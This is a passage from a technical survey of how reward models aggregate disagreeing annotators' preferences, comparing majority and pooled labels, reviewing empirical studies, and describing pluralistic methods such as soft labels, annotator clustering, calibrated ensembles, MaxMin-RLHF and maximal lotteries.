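Pooled labels give 13% to C, which is nobody's first choice, and give A well below its share of supporters. Majority labels give B almost nothing, even though 49 people prefer it.

In the three-bloc example, group preference matching would make A the most frequent answer, at 40%, although 60 of the 100 annotators rank A last. Under Xiao and colleagues' definition, the probabilities also seem to depend on how the developer divides the annotators, although the paper states that they don't. Suppose 50 people rank A, B, C and 50 rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so treating everyone as one group gives each answer a probability of one third, while treating them as two groups, one for each ranking,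 gives A and C one half each and B zero.

### How shared features can override everyone

So far, each answer's score could change independently of the others. A real preference model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Its scores can then fail to reflect even a unanimous preference.

Ge, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2024) studied linear scores, which multiply each feature of an answer by a fixed weight and add up the results. A preference model works this way if developers keep a language model's internal features unchanged and train only a final layer.

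In a simplified case, a reward model scores each answer by multiplying its word count by a single weight. Suppose a prompt has answers of 100, 110 and 400 words. All the annotators prefer the 100-word answer to the 110-word one, because the extra ten words contain a mistake, but 80% prefer the 400-word answer to each of the others. A positive weight fits the two comparisons with the 400-word answer and a negative weight fits the unanimous one, so no weight fits all three.

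The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a positive weight of about 0.0045 per word. The model therefore scores the answer with the mistake slightly higher and predicts that 51% of people would prefer it. The positive weight raises the loss on this pair only slightly because the two answers differ by just ten words, whereas a negative weight would make the predictions about the long answer much worse.

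As Halpern and colleagues present it, the theorem extends beyond this example to losses that depend on how far the loser's score exceeds the winner's. The loss must somewhere be lower than it is at equal scores, and it must be either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions. For every such loss, there are features and annotators for which the fitted linear scores reverse a unanimous preference. Micha adds that linear Bradley-Terry scores can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking even when some weights would do so.

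Xiao and colleagues report that, with linear scores, majority labels recover a consistent majority ranking if the model can represent it, but unanimity can still fail. In the example above, majority labels would still produce a positive weight.

The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not that they are common. A feature that detected the mistake would fix the example, and large preference models have many features that developers often adjust during training. Halpern and colleagues mention later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the result to richer models. The practical risk is probably greatest when two answers differ in something the model barely represents, which could easily include an unfamiliar insult that a minority objects to.

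### A minority with much at stake

Neither majority labels nor pooled labels record how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to provide less of it. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

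Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes. A reward model trained on pooled labels would then score the grant information log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, below the alternative. Majority labels would widen that gap without limit, but the grant information would score lower either way. With only two answers, Borda and Copeland both reduce to a majority vote.

The comparison might look very different if we could measure the benefits. Suppose each high-income student loses 1 point in time wasted on the information, and each low-income student gains 20 points from it. The average effect is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But the annotators would make the same choices if low-income students gained only 1 point, and the average effect would then be −0.6 points.

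Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices between two answers can always rank the answers by average benefit. In their proof, option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

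They also identify a case in which pooling works. If the value people place on each answer varies around an average, and the variation is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. These conditions describe random error reasonably well but fit the Pell Grant case poorly, because differences in income make people's values vary much more for that information than for other content.

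It would be wrong to conclude that pooled labels are always kinder to people with strong preferences. Another example in the paper has three options:

| Option | Value to people | Average value | Total win share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 1.2 |
| b | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.5 |

Option a has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Majority labels therefore rank a first, but pooled labels rank b first because 90% of people prefer b to c. The majority has the most at stake here, and majority voting serves it better than pooling does.

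An experiment in the same paper shows a similar clash in real preference data. Annotators judged some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a model couldn't infer the standard from the prompt. They then trained preference models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

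| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Its training data included the harmlessness labels, but the model could not apply them separately when safety mattered most. The two standards represented two groups of annotators, so this is indirect evidence about disagreements between people. GPT-3.5's relabelling was also imperfect, matching the original human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same standard.

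### From scores to answers

Training the language model against the scores can create a second winner-take-all step. Under the usual objective, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Dividing a score by a small β magnifies every gap. This is why, in the earlier example with two answers that started out equally likely, a 60–40 split stayed 60–40 at β = 1 but became about 98–2 at β = 0.1.

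Even a tiny lead can grow this way. A 51–49 split becomes about 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

In the two-bloc example, the percentages in the earlier table are how often the language model would produce each answer at β = 1 if it started with all three equally likely. At β = 0.1, the pooled scores make it produce B about 99.9% of the time, and the majority scores make it produce A even more consistently. Pooling preserves the smaller bloc's influence on the scores, but the model trained on pooled labels still gives one answer almost every time, and the larger bloc almost never sees its favourite.

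The trained model also depends on the starting model. At β = 1, it reproduces the 60–40 split only because both answers were equally likely at the start. If the starting model already gave the more popular answer 90% of the time, the trained model would give it 93% of the time. If the starting model gave it 10% of the time, the trained model would give it only 14% of the time. The scores control how much each answer gains or loses relative to the starting model. Halpern and colleagues show that when the labels are pooled, the probabilities of answers with higher Borda scores grow by a larger factor.

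Researchers call the narrowing of a model's answers during this stage "preference collapse". In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe how stronger optimisation can concentrate a model on a few highly scored answers, even when the scores would support a wider range. They cite work reporting that this amplifies majority views and makes answers less diverse.

Narrowing the range of answers can be an improvement. If the two answers give different doses of a medicine and 60% of competent annotators choose the correct one, a model that gives the wrong dose 2% of the time is much better than one that gives it 40% of the time. The same narrowing does harm when annotators disagree because their tastes or values differ, and neither the scores nor β indicates which case applies.

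## What studies of disagreeing annotators have found

Studies of real annotators give mixed evidence for the theory that majority labels discard minority views and make preference models overconfident. Majority voting did clearly worse than other methods in one experiment, but about as well in others. Some studies trained language models or reward models, some trained classifiers (models that sort text into categories), and some only compared labels.

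### Voting on graded ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a trained language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer. People rated the same answer differently in 85.3% of cases, counting even one-point differences.

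The team turned the toxicity ratings into five training datasets, each handling disagreement differently. They used each dataset to train seven language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The table shows the average change compared with the same models before DPO.

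| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Majority voting was barely better than using one person's rating, and requiring full agreement removed most of the benefit.

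Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average is also a single label that doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. A dissenting rating can change the average without changing the majority label. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity, the majority label is 1 and the average is 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using majority labels for graded ratings, but weaker evidence that a model needs data showing the disagreement itself.

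The amount of data may explain some of the differences. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while merging them leaves at most 1,761 labels. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed leaves about 240 to 270, so the poor result of that method may have little to do with lost perspectives. Quantity probably doesn't explain why averaging beat voting, unless many answers had no majority. That could well have happened with five categories, since three people might give ratings of 2, 3 and 5.

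Another limitation is that the experiment used GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model better serves people who disagree about what is toxic. The participants never judged the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show whether those in the minority preferred the models trained on every rating.

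### Differences between groups and within them

The same study reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a reduction in odds, from an odds ratio of 0.821. If 50% of women rated an answer at or above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of otherwise similar men would do so. Black participants had 58% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for sensitivity. Political orientation had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

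Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the same measure. This difference is statistically significant but less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a vote. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

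People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. These groups, unlike those in the earlier examples, therefore did not judge as blocs. A majority vote among women would discard many women's judgments, and a vote among everyone would not always favour the same group.

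All the prompts were about gender, and the sample had relatively few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities. The study shows that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but it didn't test whether majority voting made the models worse for any group.

### Reward models on divided comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual judgments behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They called a comparison "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons were diverging. The HelpSteer2 figure includes items that the dataset's creators had removed for high disagreement.

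The researchers then read samples of these comparisons to work out why people had disagreed. They could assign several causes to one item.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, since people differ in how much detail they want. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators, and when three of them labelled the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately. An annotator who missed a factual error in a long answer might look like someone who prefers long answers.

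Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, using either majority labels or all the individual labels. They tested each model on 500 comparisons, measuring how often its preferred answer matched an individual annotator's choice and whether a small gap between its two scores indicated that people disagreed. The second measure was the probability that the model would rank a random diverging comparison as more divisive than a random comparison with high agreement, for which random guessing would get 0.5.

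| Dataset | Labels | Matches annotators' choices | Detects disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| MultiPref | All | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2 | All | 67.8% | 0.489 |

These figures are for Bradley-Terry models. Those trained on majority labels matched annotators' choices slightly more often, but with 500 comparisons the differences could easily be due to chance. The test also favours majority labels, because a model that always sides with the majority gets the highest possible score. If three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, picking A matches 75% of their choices and picking B matches 25%.

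Neither kind of label produced a model that could detect disagreement. The models' detection scores were slightly below 0.5, so they tended to be a little more decisive when people were divided. This may be because people often disagree about conspicuous differences such as length, and those differences may also produce large gaps in score.

Pooling made the models less confident, as the theory predicts, but the drop was general and they did not learn where people disagreed. When MultiPref annotators largely agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. Confidence also fell, from 66% to 58%, on comparisons that most annotators called a tie.

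This weakens a practical argument for pooling. In the earlier calculations, the votes on a pair could directly determine the gap between its two scores. A real reward model has to predict the scores of new answers from their text, so it has to learn what kinds of difference divide people. Neither set of labels was enough for a model with one score per answer. (The same paper had more success with models that predict a spread of scores.)

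*ResponseRank* found that training on soft labels from MultiPref did not improve a Bradley-Terry model's score on RewardBench. The soft-label model, which used the level of annotator agreement as its target, scored 0.4 percentage points below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a difference well within the range of chance. The paper suggests that the soft-label model may have overfitted to its training data. The ordinary model used one randomly chosen annotator's label, not a majority vote, so the result doesn't show that voting would have done better than soft labels.

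### Classifiers for hateful and offensive posts

Muhumuza and colleagues compared majority labels with alternatives in a different kind of model. They used HateXplain, the 20,148 social media posts in which they had compared annotators' highlighted words. Annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive", and none chose "normal".

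The researchers see this concentration as further evidence of different thresholds for hate. Disagreement was also most common on posts labelled offensive, at 67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hateful posts and 35.5% for normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle category and annotators can depart from it in either direction, so careless labelling could produce a similar pattern. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post can't settle the matter, and the dataset has no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

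The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels, one learned from soft labels, and one learned to predict each annotator's labels and then averaged the predictions.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
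| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

A classifier trained on soft labels was no more accurate than one trained on majority labels on any group of disputed posts tested in the paper. Predicting each annotator's label separately lowered accuracy on disputed posts. The advantage of both methods was that they were less confident than the majority-label classifier when they were wrong.

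Some drop in accuracy on disputed posts is inevitable when a test allows only one correct label per post, though Muhumuza and colleagues treat the 22-point drop as a sign that the labels are unreliable. If two annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", a randomly chosen one of the three would match the majority only 67% of the time. A classifier that agreed with the dissenter would count as wrong even if the dissenter had a good reason. The test therefore can't measure how well a classifier represents minority views, and the confidence figures are better evidence of a problem with majority labels.

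Bachmann and colleagues report that soft labels have improved predictions in several other settings. The HateXplain result doesn't contradict this, because it covers one dataset with three votes per post, which limits soft labels to a few values, such as one-third or two-thirds. The researchers hypothesize that reward models have the same problem, but they did not test any.

### Earlier work on annotators and averages

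Much of this research builds on studies of how people label text. According to Chua and colleagues, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Mark Díaz showed in 2021 that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. In 2022, the same three researchers argued that predicting each annotator's label can recover minority perspectives. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues found in 2021 that standard tests overstate how well models do on subjective tasks, because they compare predictions with merged labels instead of individual ones. In 2022 they proposed "jury learning", which lets a developer choose the mix of people whose judgments a model predicts. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) uses the majority-vote classifier from the 2022 paper by Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz as a baseline. The separate-annotator classifier in the HateXplain study follows that paper's method, and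 it did worst on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that averaging the separate predictions may have obscured the minority views again.

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world judged whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers or pedestrians in various accidents. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the weight each person gives to each feature of an accident, then averages the weights into a single model. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, summarises a mathematical analysis of this method that he carried out with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton. They considered two groups, each with identical members, and found that the smaller group gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest.

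A simple case shows why. Suppose only two features matter, 70% of people have the weights u, and 30% have the weights v. Both sets of weights are vectors of length 1. The averaged model uses

$$w = 0.7u + 0.3v$$

If u and v are at right angles, w points about 23 degrees away from u and 67 degrees from v. The minority then wins about 26% of the choices on which the groups disagree, assuming those choices are spread evenly over all directions. If the groups are almost opposed, with 170 degrees between u and v, the minority wins only about 4%. It would win none under a majority vote on each choice, provided everyone voted, so the minority still does better under averaging than under voting.

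The analysis also found that the majority can sometimes misreport its preferences to cancel out the minority's influence. This result applies to two idealised groups and doesn't measure how real participants behave. Feffer notes that choosing one person's weights at random would avoid under-representing the minority, but people might dislike having a stranger decide for them.

### When different people supply the labels

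A majority label also depends on who is on the panel. To avoid having to break tied votes in MultiPref, Jha first looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The first figure also includes cases where one group rated the responses as tied.

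Jha describes 9.2% as a minimum, since these are the easier comparisons. The two experts gave different labels on about half of the full dataset. But the figure doesn't show that expertise caused the reversals. Suppose 80% of all potential annotators, expert or not, prefer answer A. If two randomly drawn pairs of annotators are each unanimous, they choose opposite answers 11% of the time. Small panels can therefore produce reversals like these even if experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences.

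Despite the reversals, both pools ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, another dataset of comparisons, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items but ranked six models identically. A ranking averages over many comparisons, so reversals in favour of a model can cancel out reversals against it.

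This is reassuring for some uses of majority labels, but Jha argues that the identical MultiPref rankings were partly luck. Changing the pool moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and 2.8 percentage points. Two of the models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When he repeatedly resampled the comparisons, the two pools' rankings differed in 28% of cases. He estimates that with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one changing place would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. These estimates assume that the shifts for different models are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Six models are too few to test that assumption well.

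It isn't clear how much the choice of pool matters for a reward model. Jha suggests that training is more vulnerable than ranking because it uses the label on each item, but he didn't train any reward models. Training also combines evidence from many items, so random reversals might partly cancel there too, but systematic differences would not. For example, if experts consistently preferred shorter answers, a reward model trained on their labels could learn to score shorter answers higher.

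Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and these judges can also favour one side of a disagreement. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. He doesn't know why, and he withdrew his first explanation when the data contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref comparisons where people diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When people disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who tests a model with such a judge may therefore reward one side's view even without using a majority vote.

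### More than one acceptable answer

Annotators who choose different answers may still accept each other's choices. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, individual participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of 321 cases, and 79% of prompts had more than one answer with majority support. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for the accepted answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

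The effect was largest for answers in the third position, C. They won, outright or after a tie-break, on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted them on 73. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts and those in position B on 36, even though participants accepted B slightly more often overall (220 times, against 212 for A). Since many prompts had ties for the most accepted answer, the tie-breaking method may account for much of A's lead.

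The 79% figure is less surprising given how often participants accepted answers. They marked 625 of 963 answers as acceptable, or about 65%. If each person had a 65% chance of accepting any answer, regardless of its content, an answer would get at least two of three approvals about 72% of the time. At least two of a prompt's three answers would reach that threshold on about 80% of prompts, almost exactly the observed rate. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that the accepted answers reflect distinct cultural perspectives. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, but the paper presents only a few examples.

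The study also found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, which counts against the idea that they were simply careless. But the researchers told participants there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept several. They also did not train a reward model, so the study shows what a single-winner target leaves out of the data but not how that would affect a model's behaviour.

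### Lost information and harm to groups

The studies support different conclusions about majority labels, partly because they test different systems.

| Study | System trained | Result for majority labels | Evidence about groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Language models | Reduced toxicity less than averaging or keeping every rating | Different groups' ratings produced slightly different models |
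| Zhang and colleagues | Reward models | About as accurate as pooled labels, and no better at detecting disagreement | None |
| Muhumuza and colleagues | Classifiers | As accurate as soft labels, but more confident when wrong | None |
| Jha | None | Often depended on the panel, but gave the same ranking of six models | Experts and crowdworkers compared |
| Chua and colleagues | None | Single-winner targets left out widely accepted answers | Too few people to compare groups |

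All five studies provide evidence that merging judgments loses information, but none shows that majority labels made a trained model worse for an identifiable minority. To show this, researchers would need to know each annotator's group, train one model on majority labels and another on an alternative, and ask members of each group to judge the models' answers. Ali and colleagues came closest, because they recorded participants' backgrounds and trained both kinds of model, but they tested the effects of group and of majority voting in separate experiments and used another model to judge the answers.

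The best evidence of harm to a group comes from research on labels. Muhumuza and colleagues describe a 2023 paper in which Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein argue that the majority can be systematically wrong when the people targeted by a statement are a minority of the annotators. Fleisig and her coauthors also show that predicting the targeted group's ratings recovers information that voting discards. This fits the earlier example of an insult that most annotators don't recognise, but the research covers judgments of offensive text, not general preferences between a chatbot's answers.

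The studies also leave the main argument for voting largely untested. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in an answer contributed to 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In these cases, a vote might help by outvoting annotators who missed the error. But the accuracy figures combine these cases with disagreements about length, formatting and taste, so a benefit on factual questions and a loss elsewhere could cancel out.

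## Ways to keep minority orderings, and their costs

Developers can keep more of what a minority wants by changing the labels, the reward models or the rule for choosing answers. Most of these changes need data or decisions that a majority vote doesn't.

| Method | What it does | What it needs beyond a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Trains on the share of annotators on each side | Only the vote counts |
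| Annotator clustering | Predicts a separate label for each group of like-minded annotators | Annotator identities, items that several people judged, a number of groups |
| Pairwise calibration | Trains several reward models whose weighted votes match the annotators' shares | Vote counts and several models |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Trains the language model for whichever group it serves worst | Annotator identities, a number of groups, scores that are comparable between groups |
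| Maximal lotteries | Chooses answers at random, with probabilities set by pairwise majorities | A training method that compares answers with each other |

### Soft labels

In the two-bloc example, where 51 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A, the soft labels are 0.51 for A over B, 0.51 for A over C and 1 for B over C. A project that already collects votes can record these shares without collecting more annotations.

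Soft labels didn't make the HateXplain classifier more accurate on disputed posts, but they made it less confident when it misclassified posts that annotators were split on calling hateful or offensive.

Small panels limit what a soft label can record. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time. An and colleagues show that a unanimous soft label pushes the two answers' scores apart without limit, just as a hard label does. Over many similar items the vote shares still average 70%, but an unusual item might not have enough similar items to correct its label. Adding one imaginary vote to each side would help, since it turns a 3–0 vote into 4–1 and lowers the label from 1 to 0.8.

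Soft labels also preserve annotators' mistakes. Suppose a medical question has one right answer, and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time. The majority of a 25-person panel is right 98.3% of the time. Soft labels from the same panel give the right answer a weight of 0.7 on average, so a model trained on them learns to assign the wrong answer a 30% probability, however many annotators the project hires. The model still scores the right answer higher, but with much less confidence than the evidence supports.

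A reward model with one score per answer learns the same thing from soft labels as from pooled labels, so it still ranks B first in the two-bloc example.

### Grouping annotators who agree

If researchers know which annotator gave each label, they can look for groups of annotators who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. They measured each pair of annotators' chance-corrected agreement on the items both had labelled, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group annotators who agreed. They took a majority vote within each group to get that group's label. They then trained classifiers to predict every group's label, and took a majority vote among the predictions for the final answer.

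Clustering suits the two-bloc example. If the same 100 people judged many prompts and split the same way each time, the algorithm would find the two blocs, and the classifier would learn both orderings.

The table shows average scores on a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Majority labels | Best clustered method |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 55.1 |
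| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

These gains look large, but some of them probably come from failed training runs. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of posts are neutral. A classifier that answered "neutral" every time would score 26.5, exactly the reported score for majority labels. The same calculation comes very close to the majority-label scores for Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin and Kinyarwanda. Without those four datasets, majority labels average 52.6 on sentiment, and the clustered method with the best overall average gets 48.3. (This comparison is tilted towards majority labels, because it removes only their failures, and at least one clustered classifier seems to have failed the same way.)

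Most of the datasets also had so few annotators that each person formed a "group" of one, so only 15 datasets tested clustering itself. Belay and colleagues scored every method by how well its final answer matched the majority label. A higher score therefore means that the method predicts the majority better, but doesn't show that minority views reached the output.

The final vote also gives each group one vote, whatever its size. If one group has 60 annotators and two others have 20 each, the 40 people in the smaller groups can outvote the 60. A developer could weight the groups by size, but then a group with more than half the annotators would win every time.

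Clustering also requires the same people to judge the same items, which rules out datasets such as PRISM. It can group annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way and treat their mistake as a perspective. But it takes much less storage than training a model for every annotator. For the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, separate models for 11 annotators would take up 11 times the 2.24 GB of a single model, whereas clustering needs at most three models.

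### Several reward models that match the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the need for identities. It trains a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each one a weight. Each model "votes" for the answer it scores higher, so the ensemble's predicted share for X over Y is

$$\hat{p}(X,Y) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(X) > r_j(Y)\big]$$

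Here α_j is the weight of reward model j, and the bracketed term is 1 if that model scores X above Y and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the predicted share of annotators who prefer X to Y matches the actual share. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

In the two-bloc example, a reward model that ranks A, B, C, weighted 0.51, and another that ranks B, C, A, weighted 0.49, together match the shares exactly. No other mix of orderings does, so calibration recovers both blocs without information about who belongs to which.

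It can fail to do so with three blocs. Both mixes below imply shares of 40% for A over B, 40% for A over C and 65% for B over C.

| Ordering | Three-bloc annotators | Another calibrated mix |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 5% |
| C, B, A | 35% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 25% | 60% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 35% |

Nobody ranks C first in the second mix, although 35 of the 100 actual annotators do. An ensemble could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still leave out the second-largest bloc. The paper acknowledges that pairwise data can't show which mix is correct or how many people put each answer first. That would take fuller data, such as whole rankings.

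The paper proves that a small ensemble is enough for approximate calibration. If a developer could copy the preferences of k annotators chosen at random, the expected calibration error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, that is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The paper's shortcut is to train one reward model on soft labels, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights, and repeat.

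In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than is possible for a single model that always picks one side. Gains tapered off at about six models. But the single-model error is easy to beat when people are closely divided. Two reward models with opposite rankings and equal weights would predict 50% for every pair, and even that useless ensemble beats the best possible single model if the majority side averages less than 75% of the vote. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so the results on those two datasets are weak evidence that ensembles help.

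The other two datasets are a harder test. The disagreements in PersonalLLM come from AI models' scores, so Reddit TL;DR, a set of human judgments about summaries, is the best evidence. Even there, the single model could only output 0% or 100%, so the comparison doesn't show that an ensemble beats a single Bradley-Terry model that learns its probabilities from soft labels.

### Protecting the worst-off group

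Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The developer first chooses a number of groups. An algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. Training the language model then aims for

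$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r_u is the reward model for group u, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, each round of training finds the group with the lowest average score and improves the language model for that group.

In the two-bloc example, suppose each person gets 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy gives A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, which is worth 4/3 points to each bloc. The result would be the same if one bloc had 99 members and the other had one, because the formula doesn't include bloc size.

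Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model can serve a small group badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. The model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger.

They then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained language model's answers to those of the starting model. The table shows the results for the second group in each of three pairs of simulated groups.

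| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| One reward model, equal data | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the second group in all three rows. But it seems to have learned its groups from an equal mix of users, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is between 2 and 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so 2 points is about one answer. GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers, and the simulated groups were far more clear-cut than real ones, so the test shows that the method can work but isn't evidence about real people.

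The main objection to choosing the policy that does best for the worst-off group is that a small group can veto what everyone else prefers. Suppose 98 people value answer A at 10 and B at 1, while two people value A at 0 and B at 1. The chosen policy always gives B, so the 98 people lose 9 points each so that the other two can gain 1 each. The result is the same if those two have misread the guidelines.

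Deciding who is worst off is also technically difficult. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding ten to every score in one group's reward model could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The developer has to choose a common zero and unit, the same problem faced by anyone who tries to maximise expected choiceworthiness across moral theories.

### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery uses only the margins between answers. Let M(X, Y) be the number of people who prefer X to Y minus the number who prefer Y to X. A lottery that gives each answer X the probability p(X) is maximal if

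$$\sum_X p(X)\,M(X,Y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every answer } Y$$

In other words, no answer Y beats the lottery on average.

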